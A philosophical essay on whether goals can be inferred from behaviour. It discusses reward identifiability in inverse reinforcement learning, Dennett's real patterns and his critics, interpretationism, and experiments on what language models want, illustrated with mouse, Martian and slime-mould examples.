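According to McGregor and colleagues, this challenges attempts to detect agents from their behaviour, including Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, because knowing that a policy is the unique best way to achieve something tells us only that it is deterministic. But Orseau and colleagues compared short lists of goals with short rules, and the environment that punishes every departure from the policy isn't short. It contains a complete copy of the policy, as the greedy pair's reward function does. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to rank interpretations,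 and they doubt that interpretations of this kind are ever useful.

They suspect that a ranking would have to account for agents' limitations, which already change the result about random policies. For example, a forgetful driver passes two identical exits, and only the second leads home. Always taking the exit fails, and so does always driving on. Tossing a coin at each exit works a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do. A random policy can therefore be the only optimal one among policies without memory.

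Different combinations of goals and beliefs can also explain the same behaviour in an agent that learns. McGregor and colleagues give an abstract example that we can adapt to a turtle that wants at least one of its nests to survive. In nine years out of ten, the first nest survives and a second would survive only high on the beach. In the tenth, the first nest fails and a second survives only near the water. The turtle can't tell which kind of year it is, so it should build the second nest near the water, where that nest would survive if the first failed. An observer could say that the turtle believes it is a bad year and wants the second nest to survive. They could also say that it thinks a good year is 90% likely and only cares about the second nest if the first has failed. Building near the water is optimal under both descriptions.

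### Which assumptions identify the goal?

Some ambiguity about rewards, such as their scale, is harmless. Other ambiguity disappears if the agent is rational and we observe it in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can remain however many environments we observe, because we don't know the planner in any of them. To solve it, we have to add assumptions about the planner.

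The simplest assumption is that the agent is perfectly rational. For the mouse in the two rooms, this wrongly implies that going right is at least as good as going left in room B. Even when the assumption is true, it lets us infer only which move is better, not by how much.

A noisily rational planner like MEG's reveals more, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how much they matter. If each move has a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward to expect after it, then

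Q(left) − Q(right) = (1/β) ln (P(left) / P(right))

With β = 1, a mouse that goes left 88% of the time values going left about 2 units more than going right. But the mirror still misleads the observer. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, an agent that repeats the same mistake appears to prefer the result.

Joar Skalse and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly what remains unknown under assumptions like these in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose we know β, the environment and the discount factor γ, by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. The policy of a noisily rational agent then determines its reward function except for two kinds of change. One redistributes reward among the chance results of a move without changing the average. The other, called potential shaping, replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by

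R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function of the agent's situation. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting point, which is the same whatever the agent does. Neither change affects how policies rank in the environment we know, so a helper working there can ignore both.

This is a strong result, but it depends on correct assumptions. Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied wrong assumptions in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A mistake about β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards, but a mistake about the discount factor or how the environment works can give the wrong preferences.

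For example, suppose a mouse can have a small piece of cheese now, worth 1, or a large piece one step later, worth 1.5. Its discount factor is 0.5, so the large piece is worth only 0.75 to it now, and with β = 1 it takes the small piece 56% of the time. An observer who knows that the small piece is worth 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 calculates from these choices that the large piece is worth 0.83. The observer wrongly concludes that the mouse values the large piece less than the small one, when it takes the small piece more often because it is impatient.

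In later work, Skalse and Abate found that even slight errors of this kind can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. They also studied agents that don't discount future rewards at a constant rate, since people often don't seem to either. The behaviour of such agents generally doesn't provide enough information to identify the best policy, even if the observer's model of the planner is correct.

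Another approach is to learn the planner from cases where we already know the goal. If we are sure that a hungry mouse wants food, we can watch it in room B, learn how the mirror affects its behaviour, and correct for that effect when we don't know what the mouse wants. This requires the planner to stay the same when the goal changes. Researchers have also inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, by allowing only a few kinds of planner. How well this works depends on whether those planners include the agent's actual biases.

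People face the same problem when they interpret one another, yet they often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn by observing behaviour. One of these assumptions may be the principle of rational action, which infants seem to apply to a jumping ball.

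## Does efficient prediction make a goal real?

A sceptic could accept that "the mouse wants cheese" predicts the mouse's moves better than any other description of similar length, and still call the want a convenient fiction. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied that a description which predicts so well corresponds to something in the world. He compared beliefs with centres of gravity, which are abstract points that physicists use in calculations about real forces. He contrasted these with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as precisely defined but useless.

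### Bars, dots and a chess player

Dennett's computer printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, so a clean frame shows five black bars. The program added random noise, a little in some frames and a lot in others, and in the noisiest frame nobody can see the bars.

Dennett decides whether a frame contains a pattern by counting the bits needed to send it. Sending the colour of every dot, which he calls the bit map, takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the bars, which might take 40 bits, and then list the dots that don't fit. If 1% of the dots have the wrong colour (1% noise), arithmetic coding can list them in about 73 bits, for a total of about 113. With 25% noise, as in two of Dennett's frames, the list takes about 730 bits and the total is about 770, which is shorter than the bit map. Above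 about 38% noise, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes more bits than the bit map.

For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description. Naming the frames A to F doesn't count as a short description, because a system with a name for every possible frame would need names up to 900 bits long.

He moves from patterns of dots to agents using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. Anyone who knows the state of the whole grid can calculate its future exactly. Some groups of cells travel across the grid, and a large enough arrangement of them would work as a general-purpose computer, which could play chess against itself. William Poundstone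 estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across.

We could predict the machine's next chess move by updating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. We could also work out the best move and expect the machine to make it. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but a person can do it in their head.

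Dennett doesn't set out his argument in steps, but we can reconstruct it like this:

1. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map.
2. Treating people, animals and some machines as rational agents predicts much of their behaviour, with far less information and calculation than tracking their parts would take.
3. Such a short description can predict reliably only if there is a pattern in the behaviour.
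4. So there is a real pattern in the behaviour of these systems, and descriptions in terms of goals and beliefs capture it.
5. Having a goal or a belief consists in behaving in a way that reliably fits such a description.
6. So these systems really have goals and beliefs.

Dennett claimed only that his view was "quite possibly right". The argument depends mainly on premise 5, which comes from his 1981 paper. Without this premise, the argument shows that the behaviour is regular, but not that anything has a goal.

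### Five views of the pattern

Dennett placed himself in the middle of a range of five philosophers. At one end, Jerry Fodor rejects premise 5. He thinks that beliefs are real only if they are structures in the brain, written in an inner language, and that everyday psychology works because it detects these structures through the noise. Dennett replied that an orderly result doesn't need an explicit rule behind it. Birds' wings follow aerodynamic principles that aren't written anywhere in the bird.

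Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than everyday psychology that we will stop thinking that beliefs exist. Dennett grants that a description of every neuron would explain more of the noise than everyday psychology does. But that description might be barely shorter than a bit map, which records every detail without compression, and few people would then give up everyday psychology for it.

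Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thinks this reply misses Churchland's reason. Someone who wants a complete account of matter has no reason to prefer a shorter description, and will treat noise as a sign that the description leaves something out. Champagne answers that no science meets this standard. Newton's laws compress the positions of the planets and ignore most other facts about them, so a ban on compression would rule out orbits as well as beliefs. This argument defends compression in general, but neuroscience could still produce a better compression than everyday psychology.

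Richard Rorty holds that the pattern exists only for the people who see it. They may find everyday psychology successful partly because they encourage one another to. Dennett points out that astrologers also see and agree on patterns, but that people have got rich only by selling those patterns and never by betting on them.

Donald Davidson's position is the closest to Dennett's. Both think the pattern is in the behaviour and that this is enough to make beliefs real, but they disagree about whether two conflicting interpretations of a person could be equally correct.

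### Shorter than a list, or shortest of all?

Premise 1 requires only an improvement on the bit map, so several rival descriptions can meet it at once. After 1,000 steps with the cheese in one place, the goal-based model and the table of habits both took far fewer bits than a list of the mouse's moves. By Dennett's test, the goal and the habits are both real patterns. He accepts this, and says that two observers could both make money by betting on different patterns in the same dots.

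The lectern also passes the test. If it could move in four directions or stay still, recording 1,000 steps would take about 2,300 bits. The description "it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world" takes a little over 400 bits and predicts every step. The shorter description "it stays where it is" predicts them equally well, but premise 1 doesn't require comparing the two, so adding premise 5 implies that the lectern has a desire.

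We could exclude the lectern by requiring the goal-based model to be the most efficient one, but this stronger test needs justification. The table became more efficient than the goal-based model as the mouse's record grew, so under this test the same mouse's goal would be real in a short record but not in a long one.

James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a test of this stricter kind in 2007. They measure economy by logical depth, which is roughly the time the shortest programs take to produce the data. A pattern fails their test if a more economical one supports the same predictions. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) objects that this test allows at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one.

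His counterexample is the height of the sea. Mean sea level is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the earth's mass is unevenly distributed. It is also 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end because of influences such as tides, currents and wind. Oceanographers find all these patterns in the same measurements and don't have to choose between them.

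McAllister also rejects Dennett's weaker test, because how well a pattern compresses data depends on what else affected the data. If the mouse walks towards the cheese in a strong enough wind, "it drifts east" may compress its track better than "it is heading for the cheese", even though the mouse is trying just as hard to reach the cheese. Dennett also requires a pattern to predict new data, but that doesn't help if the wind keeps blowing.

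McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, since something must have caused every component of the data. This is not enough to show that a goal is real. We could describe any mouse's track as a walk towards the north wall plus a large correction, and something did cause each part, but the mouse need not want to reach the wall.

Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, replies to critics who invent perverse patterns of this sort that the definition shouldn't by itself rule particular examples in or out. She may be right about patterns, but premise 5 then needs a further condition to determine which patterns are goals.

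### What only the goal explains

Ross proposed one candidate condition in 2000, which Champagne quotes. A real pattern must support predictions from some physically possible point of view, and its description must be more efficient than the bit map. An observer with that point of view must also need the pattern to track something about the events. The lectern's desire fails because "it stays where it is" is enough to predict everything the lectern does. The mouse's goal passes if someone moves the cheese, since we can't predict where the mouse will go next from a table for the old position.

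Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, makes a similar demand and says more about what goals should add. He thinks we may explain behaviour in terms of wants and thoughts only if they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the unity condition.

Suppose a sea animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one kind of movement cover every case, so we don't need a desire to explain the behavior. Now suppose another animal digs, climbs, chases and waits. These movements have no common physical trigger, but they are alike in that each tends to bring the animal food in the situation where it occurs. Chemistry might explain each episode more deeply, but Bennett finds it incredible that a chemical explanation would group together exactly these episodes.

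The animal can also make mistakes, such as snapping at a piece of bark that looks like a fly. To allow for this, Bennett compares the actual situation with others that would seem similar to the animal's senses but contain food. The animal's behaviour counts as seeking food if the animal would probably have got food by behaving that way in those situations.

The same method can help to decide what the goal is. A monkey that gives an alarm call may want its companions to think there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. To support the first interpretation, we would need cases where the call tends to make them respond appropriately to a leopard without climbing.

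A thermostat fails the unity condition because one rule linking temperature to a switch covers everything it does. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards thermostats, though he also wrote that finding a very simple mechanical explanation counts against a more elaborate one in terms of beliefs. Bennett wants him to make this remark part of his theory. Behaviour can meet the condition to different degrees, and how well it does so depends partly on future science, which might find a single mechanism behind behaviour that now looks varied. But the condition gives a reason to care about the goal-based model's advantage when the cheese moves, even if a table is shorter for a mouse in one fixed situation.

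### Is a goal a compressed description of anything?

Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, questions whether Dennett's argument about dot patterns extends to agents. Dennett treats a high-level model as a compressed representation of a system's fine-grained behaviour, and Millhouse argues that the practice of data science complicates this interpretation. For example, we can recover every dot from a description of the bars and their exceptions, but we can't recover the cells of a chess-playing Game of Life pattern from "white will take the queen". That prediction may be short because it describes something other than the cells, rather than because it captures a regularity in them.

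Dennett allows inexact copies. If we don't care where the noise falls, we can describe a frame as just "bars with 25% noise". But we must then decide which errors matter, as in rate-distortion theory, and the cells themselves don't determine that choice.

Another solution is to treat the chess moves as the data. The calculations for the mouse used its moves this way, and its goal did compress them. But someone first has to turn physical events into moves, and with enough freedom in how to do this, they could find a game of chess in anything. For example, we could take 80 temperature readings from the lectern and pair each one with a move from a grandmaster's game. At about 5 bits per move, the list would take 400 bits, and we would need another list for the next game. With a chess computer, one short program can read the moves off the screen in every game.

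Millhouse's substitute test uses this difference. A system has a pattern if a short program can read the pattern off the system's physical states. According to a research brief from the Santa Fe Institute, the more complex the interpretation needed to find a pattern, the less real the pattern is likely to be.

This avoids attributing chess skill to the lectern without requiring anyone to reconstruct the cells from the moves. It still has some familiar problems, since the length of the program depends on the programming language, and a program that extracts a liking for cheese from the mouse needs only a small change to extract a dislike of cheese and a perverse planner instead.

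Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argues that the idea of a pattern is too weak to support realism about the mind. We see a man's profile in a cloud, but we might doubt that the profile belongs to the cloud. Engel thinks Dennett can handle this case, because whether data are random doesn't depend on who looks at them. He mainly objects that Dennett never explains how the pattern of beliefs and desires is related to the physical one. If the two correspond regularly, laws should connect them, which brings Dennett close to the reduction he wanted to avoid. If no laws connect them, their agreement looks like a coincidence. And if physical causes are enough to make a hand move, it isn't clear what remains for a desire to cause.

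Dennett replies to the last point with the example of a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch", which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. The size of the crowd depends much more on what passers-by take the sign to mean than on its colour or typeface. We can test this by changing the sign, and Dennett thinks this is enough to call the meaning a cause. This is a reasonable account of what experimenters mean by a cause, but it doesn't explain why the two levels agree.

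Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, finds a similar problem in physics, where the same system can be described both as particles and as a continuous material. He argues that real patterns are part of the solution, and that the rest is to treat mathematical structure as more basic than the objects in it.

Bennett suggests a more modest version of the conclusion, in which "The mouse wants cheese" could be true even if there is no such item as a want. Premise 5 supports the truth of that sentence better than it supports the existence of wants.

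### The most reasonable interpretation

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give this definition in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, and add that very simple creatures could qualify and that the view doesn't require consciousness. Premise 5 is a version of interpretationism, but many interpretationists don't choose between explanations by their length.

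Davidson asked how we could interpret a speaker whose language and beliefs we don't know. He argued that we have to assume the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, which philosophers call the principle of charity. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and must work out what he believes, wants and means. Among other things, Lewis required that Karl come out as believing and wanting what he ought to, given his life history, and as having good reasons for what he does. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Robert Williams defends the related view that the correct interpretation is the one that makes the subject most reasonable.

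Reasonableness and compression can favour different interpretations. Suppose a woman takes a tablet every morning. The shortest explanation may be that she wants to take a tablet every morning. Saying that she wants to stay healthy and believes the tablet lowers her blood pressure makes her seem more reasonable, but this explanation is longer and so far predicts nothing extra. Then her doctor replaces the tablet with a weekly injection, and she goes for the injection. The second explanation now also compresses her behaviour better. The two criteria will often converge like this, because sensible goals usually explain many different actions.

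Charity also helps where compression gives little guidance. For example, it rules out pairing a dislike of cheese with a perverse planner.

But charity can make predictions worse. Prospect theory compactly describes the Zurich students' overweighting of small chances as a bias. A charitable interpreter would look for a good reason for it, such as the pleasure of hoping for a long shot, and might produce a longer or less accurate model.

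The interpreter must also supply the standard of reasonableness. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that we can't infer what someone wants from their policy without assumptions about what is rational. Interpretationists can accept this, because they think such assumptions are part of what it means to have a desire. But someone who doubts a particular standard will still want to know why it determines what Karl really wants.

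### Could two interpretations both be right?

W. V. Quine argued that two manuals for translating a language could fit everything its speakers say and do, yet give conflicting translations, and that there would be no fact about which was correct. Davidson accepted this but thought it was harmless. The same temperature is 32 degrees in Fahrenheit and 0 degrees in Celsius, and this doesn't make temperature unreal. Differences in the scale of a utility function are harmless in the same way.

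Dennett thinks interpretations can differ in more important ways. Two might agree about most of what a person will do but make opposite predictions about something as serious as suicide. If both predict well in the long run, and each sometimes succeeds where the other fails, he thinks no deeper fact would show which one describes the person's real beliefs. He still considers an interpretation wrong if its defenders need increasingly far-fetched excuses for its failures.

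For example, suppose two goal-based models each correctly predict 80% of a person's yes-or-no choices. Both are right on 70% of the choices and both are wrong on 10%. They disagree on the other 20%, where each is right half the time. Encoding the choices with either model alone takes about 0.72 bits per choice, so code length doesn't favor either one.

However, a third model could use both interpretations. When they agree, it would assign an 87.5% probability to their shared prediction, and when they disagree, it would assign 50% to each answer. This model needs about 0.63 bits per choice and saves 87 bits over 1,000 choices. With a long enough record, the savings exceed the bits needed to state a second set of goals and beliefs. The most efficient model would then contain two interpretations without identifying either as correct, so efficiency would not always select a single goal.

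Lewis doubted that two perfect interpretations could differ this much. He said that if someone proved that all the known constraints allowed it, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Bennett agrees with Dennett that when no evidence could decide between two beliefs, there is no hidden fact about which one an animal has, but says he doesn't know how often this happens.

### What does a language model want?

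Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) have applied interpretationism to language models. (Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, instead considered internal representations as well as dispositions to act.) One difficulty is that the same model may act as a patient tutor for one user and a pirate for another, so no single set of desires seems to fit.

In a comment on the pauldfr blog, Goldstein explained that he and Lederman treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a single set for the whole model. Dung and Thormann (2026), who study accounts of language models as role-players, leave open whether such states would belong to a model, an instance of it or a single thread.

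Compression doesn't obviously settle the question. Stating a new goal for every conversation would take many bits, but the prompt often indicates the goal, and one rule for inferring it from the prompt would cover all those conversations. We could describe the result as many agents with different desires, or as one agent that wants to play whatever part the prompt suggests. If the two descriptions predict the same replies, they are nearly the same length, so it is unclear who has the goal as well as what the goal is.

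The choice affects how we read experiments. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had language models divide money between themselves and others. Most models favoured equal shares. The researchers fitted a utility function that economists use for people who dislike inequality:

U = own share − α × (amount by which the other is ahead) − β × (amount by which one is ahead oneself)

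With 10 dollars to divide, keeping everything is worth 10 − 10β and an equal split is worth 5, so a model that maximizes U chooses the equal split if β is above 0.5. The models' estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than experimenters usually find in people. But hiding the social context in the prompt, or altering the network's internal activity, reliably shifted the models towards taking more for themselves. A fixed desire for equality therefore predicts a model poorly if it is one agent across all conversations, but if each conversation is its own agent, the new prompt may have produced an agent with a different desire.

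*Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a test that comes close to Bennett's unity condition. Language models report preferring some outcomes to others, and the experimenters gave them chances to bring about those outcomes by producing better work. The quality of the work changed when the prompt urged the models to try hard, gave them a role or suggested that the task was harmful, but not when good work would have achieved an outcome they had said they preferred.

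These reported preferences help predict what the models say when asked to choose, but not how well the models work. A desire should help predict both, so on Bennett's condition the result counts against attributing one. An interpretationist could reply that the models want the outcomes but don't believe that better work will bring them about, which would predict the same results. To test this, experimenters would have to convince the models that the offer was genuine and see whether their work improved.

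## Does the answer depend on who is predicting?

Two observers of the same mouse can disagree about which model of it is the most efficient. They may have different amounts of computing power, write their models in different languages, or want the predictions for different purposes. If the mouse has a goal only because a goal-based model is the most efficient one, it could have a goal for one observer but not for the other.

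### Martians who calculate every particle

Dennett said the lectern has no beliefs, because nobody learns anything new by treating it as an agent. The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict people, however. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this makes belief depend on how clever the predictor is. Suppose Martians arrive who understand us as easily as an engineer understands a thermostat. They see Wall Street as a swarm of particles, and can calculate days ahead which ink marks will appear as the closing Dow Jones average. They can predict us without attributing goals to us, so relative to them we would have none.

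Dennett thought this result intolerable and replied that the Martians would still miss a real pattern. In his example, they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. The pattern they could miss is that he, and countless other people, could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Someone who doesn't realise that many different devices could serve as spark plugs has similarly failed to understand a car engine.

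He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and Mrs Gardner asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating such things as how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human succeeds without these calculations, which looks like magic to the Martian.

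Dennett admits that this story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes against a human already treats that human as having beliefs and wanting to win. He suggests that the human could enter disguised as a Martian, but he also thinks the flaw shows that beings who observe, theorise and communicate have to take the intentional stance towards themselves. The Martians might therefore not apply the stance to us, but they must have the idea of it.

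A member of an Oxford audience pointed out that the Martian could include the human in its calculations and know in advance what the human would predict. Dennett agreed, but answered that the Martian still wouldn't understand how a machine with so little information about the car had produced a true sentence about it.

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, object that a rolling rock would baffle this Martian just as much. If a human sees nothing on a rough slope that could stop the rock, they can predict that it will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate forwards from one instant to the next needs far more information to make the same prediction. Yet few people would say that the rock wants to reach the bottom. The Martian's surprise therefore shows only that it has missed a simpler way to predict the outcome, which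 need not involve a goal.

The Martians also have two advantages that Nozick's objection does not separate: they can calculate without limit, and they know the state of every particle. A human body contains more than 10²⁷ atoms, so describing it with even one bit per atom would take more than 10²⁷ bits. If one Martian had to tell another how to predict the stockbroker's orders, describing what he wants would take far fewer bits than describing his particles, however fast the second Martian could calculate. The message could leave out the particles only if the second Martian could already see them, as the friend can see the cheese.

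Unlimited computing power would even help the Martians find the pattern that Dennett says they would miss. They could repeat their calculation of the morning with different finger movements and find that the market did the same thing. Computing power therefore affects whether an observer needs a goal-based model, and sometimes which description is shortest, but it doesn't remove the regularity that makes such a model work.

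### A physicist who has never heard of goals

McGregor and Chrisley also argue that a predictor who reasons only about physical objects can have good reason to use something like a goal. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" of this kind, who has no notion of wanting or believing. She studies a blob 1 cm wide. In each trial, a machine releases a ball at the top of a rugged slope, and within five seconds the ball falls through one of two chutes 10 cm apart. In over 90% of trials, the blob is under that chute within five seconds. She knows the blob's starting position, final position and maximum speed, but not its path.

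She wants to predict which side of the midline the blob will be on after three seconds. She doesn't know how the blob works, so she can't calculate its path forwards, but she can reason backwards from where it will end up. Suppose it never moves faster than 2 cm per second. If it will be under the left chute at five seconds, it can be at most 4 cm from that chute at three seconds. The chute is 5 cm from the midline, so the blob must already be on the left.

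This reasoning, which McGregor and Chrisley call temporal interpolation, also works with probabilities. They show that if the release settings predict the ball's chute 99% of the time and the blob ends up under the ball 90% of the time, the blob is at least 78% likely to travel towards the side the settings indicate. A forward calculation would give an exact probability instead of a lower limit.

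She could instead list the release settings after which the blob goes left. But tiny differences at the top of the slope change where the ball falls, so the list would be long and have no obvious pattern. "The blob ends up under the ball" is much shorter. If the slope were smooth and a ball released to the left always fell on the left, a rule based on release settings would be just as short, and she would have no use for the rule about ending up under the ball.

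Something like a false belief appears when she interferes. After a lead-lined box has closed around the slope, she switches on a magnet inside it that diverts the ball to the other chute. As far as she knows, nothing about the magnet can affect the blob, so she expects the blob to move as it would have without the magnet, towards what is now the wrong chute. We would say that the blob wants to be under the ball and is mistaken about where it will fall, while she makes the same prediction from assumptions about cause and effect.

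This is a good argument that goal-based prediction isn't just a human habit. Anyone who knows more about where a system ends up than about how it works has a reason to predict it by its goals. The argument doesn't apply to Nozick's Martians, who know how everything works. McGregor and Chrisley also deliberately don't say whether the blob itself has a goal.

### A planner in two languages

An observer who measures a model's length in bits also has to choose a language to describe it in, and that choice can determine whether a goal-based model or a mechanical one is shorter.

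Suppose two observers watch the mouse take 200 steps at each position of the cheese. As before, the goal-based model is right 80% of the time and a table of the mouse's habits 90% of the time. One observer's language has a built-in command for taking the shortest path, so the planner takes 60 bits. The other's language has no such command, and the planner takes 300. In both languages, a table takes 200 bits for each cheese position, and naming a cell takes 6.6. The total lengths, including the mouse's moves, are:

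| Cheese positions | Goal-based model, built-in planner | Goal-based model, no built-in planner | Tables, either language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 274 | 514 | 325 |
| 2 | 489 | 729 | 651 |
| 3 | 703 | 943 | 976 |
| 10 | 2,204 | 2,444 | 3,255 |

With one or two cheese positions, the observers disagree about which model is shorter, although they have watched the same mouse and made no mistakes. From the third position on, they agree that the goal-based model is shorter, because each new position adds 111 bits to its advantage over the tables, while the difference between the languages stays at 240 bits. Even if the planner took 3,000 bits, they would agree from the 28th position on. If the cheese never moved, the observers would agree that the table is shorter, given a long enough record.

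Some changes of language hardly affect how short a description can be. Dennett points out that if we cut one of his noisy frames into groups of four dots and write each group as a hexadecimal digit, a reader would struggle to tell the result from a random string. But a key for turning the sixteen digits back into dots takes only 64 bits, so the bars can still shorten the description even though they are harder to see.

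An observer's existing knowledge works rather like a language. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed randomly, while novices find both equally hard. The experts, in effect, have short names for common arrangements. Similarly, someone who has spent years watching mice may need only a few words to describe a planner that a newcomer would have to describe at length.

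The choice of language is therefore a serious problem when we have only one short record of a system in one setting, and a smaller problem when we have seen the system in many settings. But we can't distinguish a goal from its reverse, however many settings we observe.

### Two people who both get rich

Observers with the same language and the same computer can still want different things from a prediction. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a noisy frame. Jones expects black and white bars, treats every exception as noise and allows for frequent errors when he looks for odds. Brown's pattern captures some regularity in what Jones calls noise. It is more complicated and takes longer to use, but Brown allows for only 5% errors. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, or richer, because his simpler method lets him place more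 bets.

Suppose Jones is right 70% of the time and places 60 one-dollar bets a minute at even odds, while Brown is right 95% of the time and places six. Jones makes 24 dollars a minute and Brown makes 5.40. If each wrong bet costs three dollars instead of one, Jones loses 12 dollars a minute and Brown still makes 4.80. The better pattern to bet on depends on the cost of a wrong bet, even when the dots are the same.

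Dennett thinks evolution and culture have made many of these choices for us. In an example he takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks its prey one at a time, while an anteater averages over a whole area of ants. Engineers make a similar choice when they use Newton's mechanics for everyday calculations, although Einstein's is more accurate.

This kind of relativity is mostly harmless, because Brown's pattern contains Jones's bars and adds to them. Someone setting a trap may need to know only that the mouse wants cheese, and someone studying the mouse's odd habits can agree that it does. Conflicting interpretations of one person, such as the two that differed about suicide, are more serious.

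### One slime mould, four disciplines

Scientists in different fields also want different things from their models. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how four disciplines would describe the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with no nervous system. In a maze with food in several places, the mould spreads down every passage, then withdraws from the unsuccessful ones until it connects the food by the shortest path.

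In Hallgren's account, a control theorist sees a network of feedback loops, each keeping the density of one stretch of the cell close to a set point. A developmental biologist sees many small regions pursuing local goals and expects them to adapt to new kinds of disturbance. A computer scientist sees a parallel search and expects the search time to increase predictably with the size of the maze. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that the mould is an agent, since it has no memory or representation of a goal, and would expect nothing learned in one maze to help in another.

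Hallgren concludes that none of these descriptions is simply wrong, and that calling something an agent is a way of compressing its behaviour for a particular purpose. In discussing the mould, Hallgren reconstructs each discipline's view from its literature and says that testing favours different models in different contexts, but doesn't describe an experiment that compares the four or measure how well any of them compresses the data.

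The control theorist's model shows why such a test would be useful. The equation is

dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ\* − ρᵢ) + β Σ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the density in stretch i, ρᵢ\* is its set point, and the sum runs over the neighbouring stretches. The first term pulls the density towards the set point, and the second evens out differences between neighbours. The densities settle into a smoothed copy of the set points, although Hallgren says that this model predicts rapid convergence to the best path. If the set points are high only near food, a dead end beside the food will hold more of the cell than the middle of the shortest path when that path is long.

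The control theorist and the computer scientist could expect the mould to take the same path and differ only about whether to call it an agent, so some of the disagreement isn't about prediction. Someone would have to score all four on the same mazes to show that each purpose has its own most efficient model.

### Relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that, for each of these four conditions, an observer has to make a separate choice before deciding whether a system meets it.

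The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that when a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model. To decide whether it has a goal, we need a principle that rules out trivial goals, since otherwise we could say a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A mouse that always goes left in one room and right in another adapts to its surroundings if we count any change in its moves, but not if we treat its whole policy as one fixed rule.

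Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to future work. The examples show that several choices are possible, but not that all are equally good. Abel and colleagues mention that we could choose a frame by how well it lets us predict. If that principle worked, the choice would not be arbitrary for anyone who wanted predictions.

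A fact can be relative and still be objective. If a passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second in a train that moves at 30, her speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. Similarly, Dennett says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. Even if two cultures attributed different beliefs to the same person, there would be facts about how accurate each culture's predictions were.

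This reply works for goals only if we specify what counts as the system, what its inputs and outputs are, and the situations in which we want to predict it. We also have to specify what the predictor knows, how long it can calculate, which language it uses and how much each kind of error matters. Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that goal-directedness is objective, are right that the difference in length between two models has no definite value until someone makes these choices. Once someone has made them, anyone who calculates the difference correctly will get the same number. For the mouse with three cheese positions and no built-in planner, the goal-based model is 33 bits shorter than the tables.

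The comparison with velocity fails in two other ways. A formula converts a speed in one frame into a speed in any other, but if a goal-based model beats its rivals in one language, we can't infer much about whether it would in another unless the margin is wide. An observer also has to choose the language before seeing the behaviour, while a physicist can safely choose a frame after seeing the motion.

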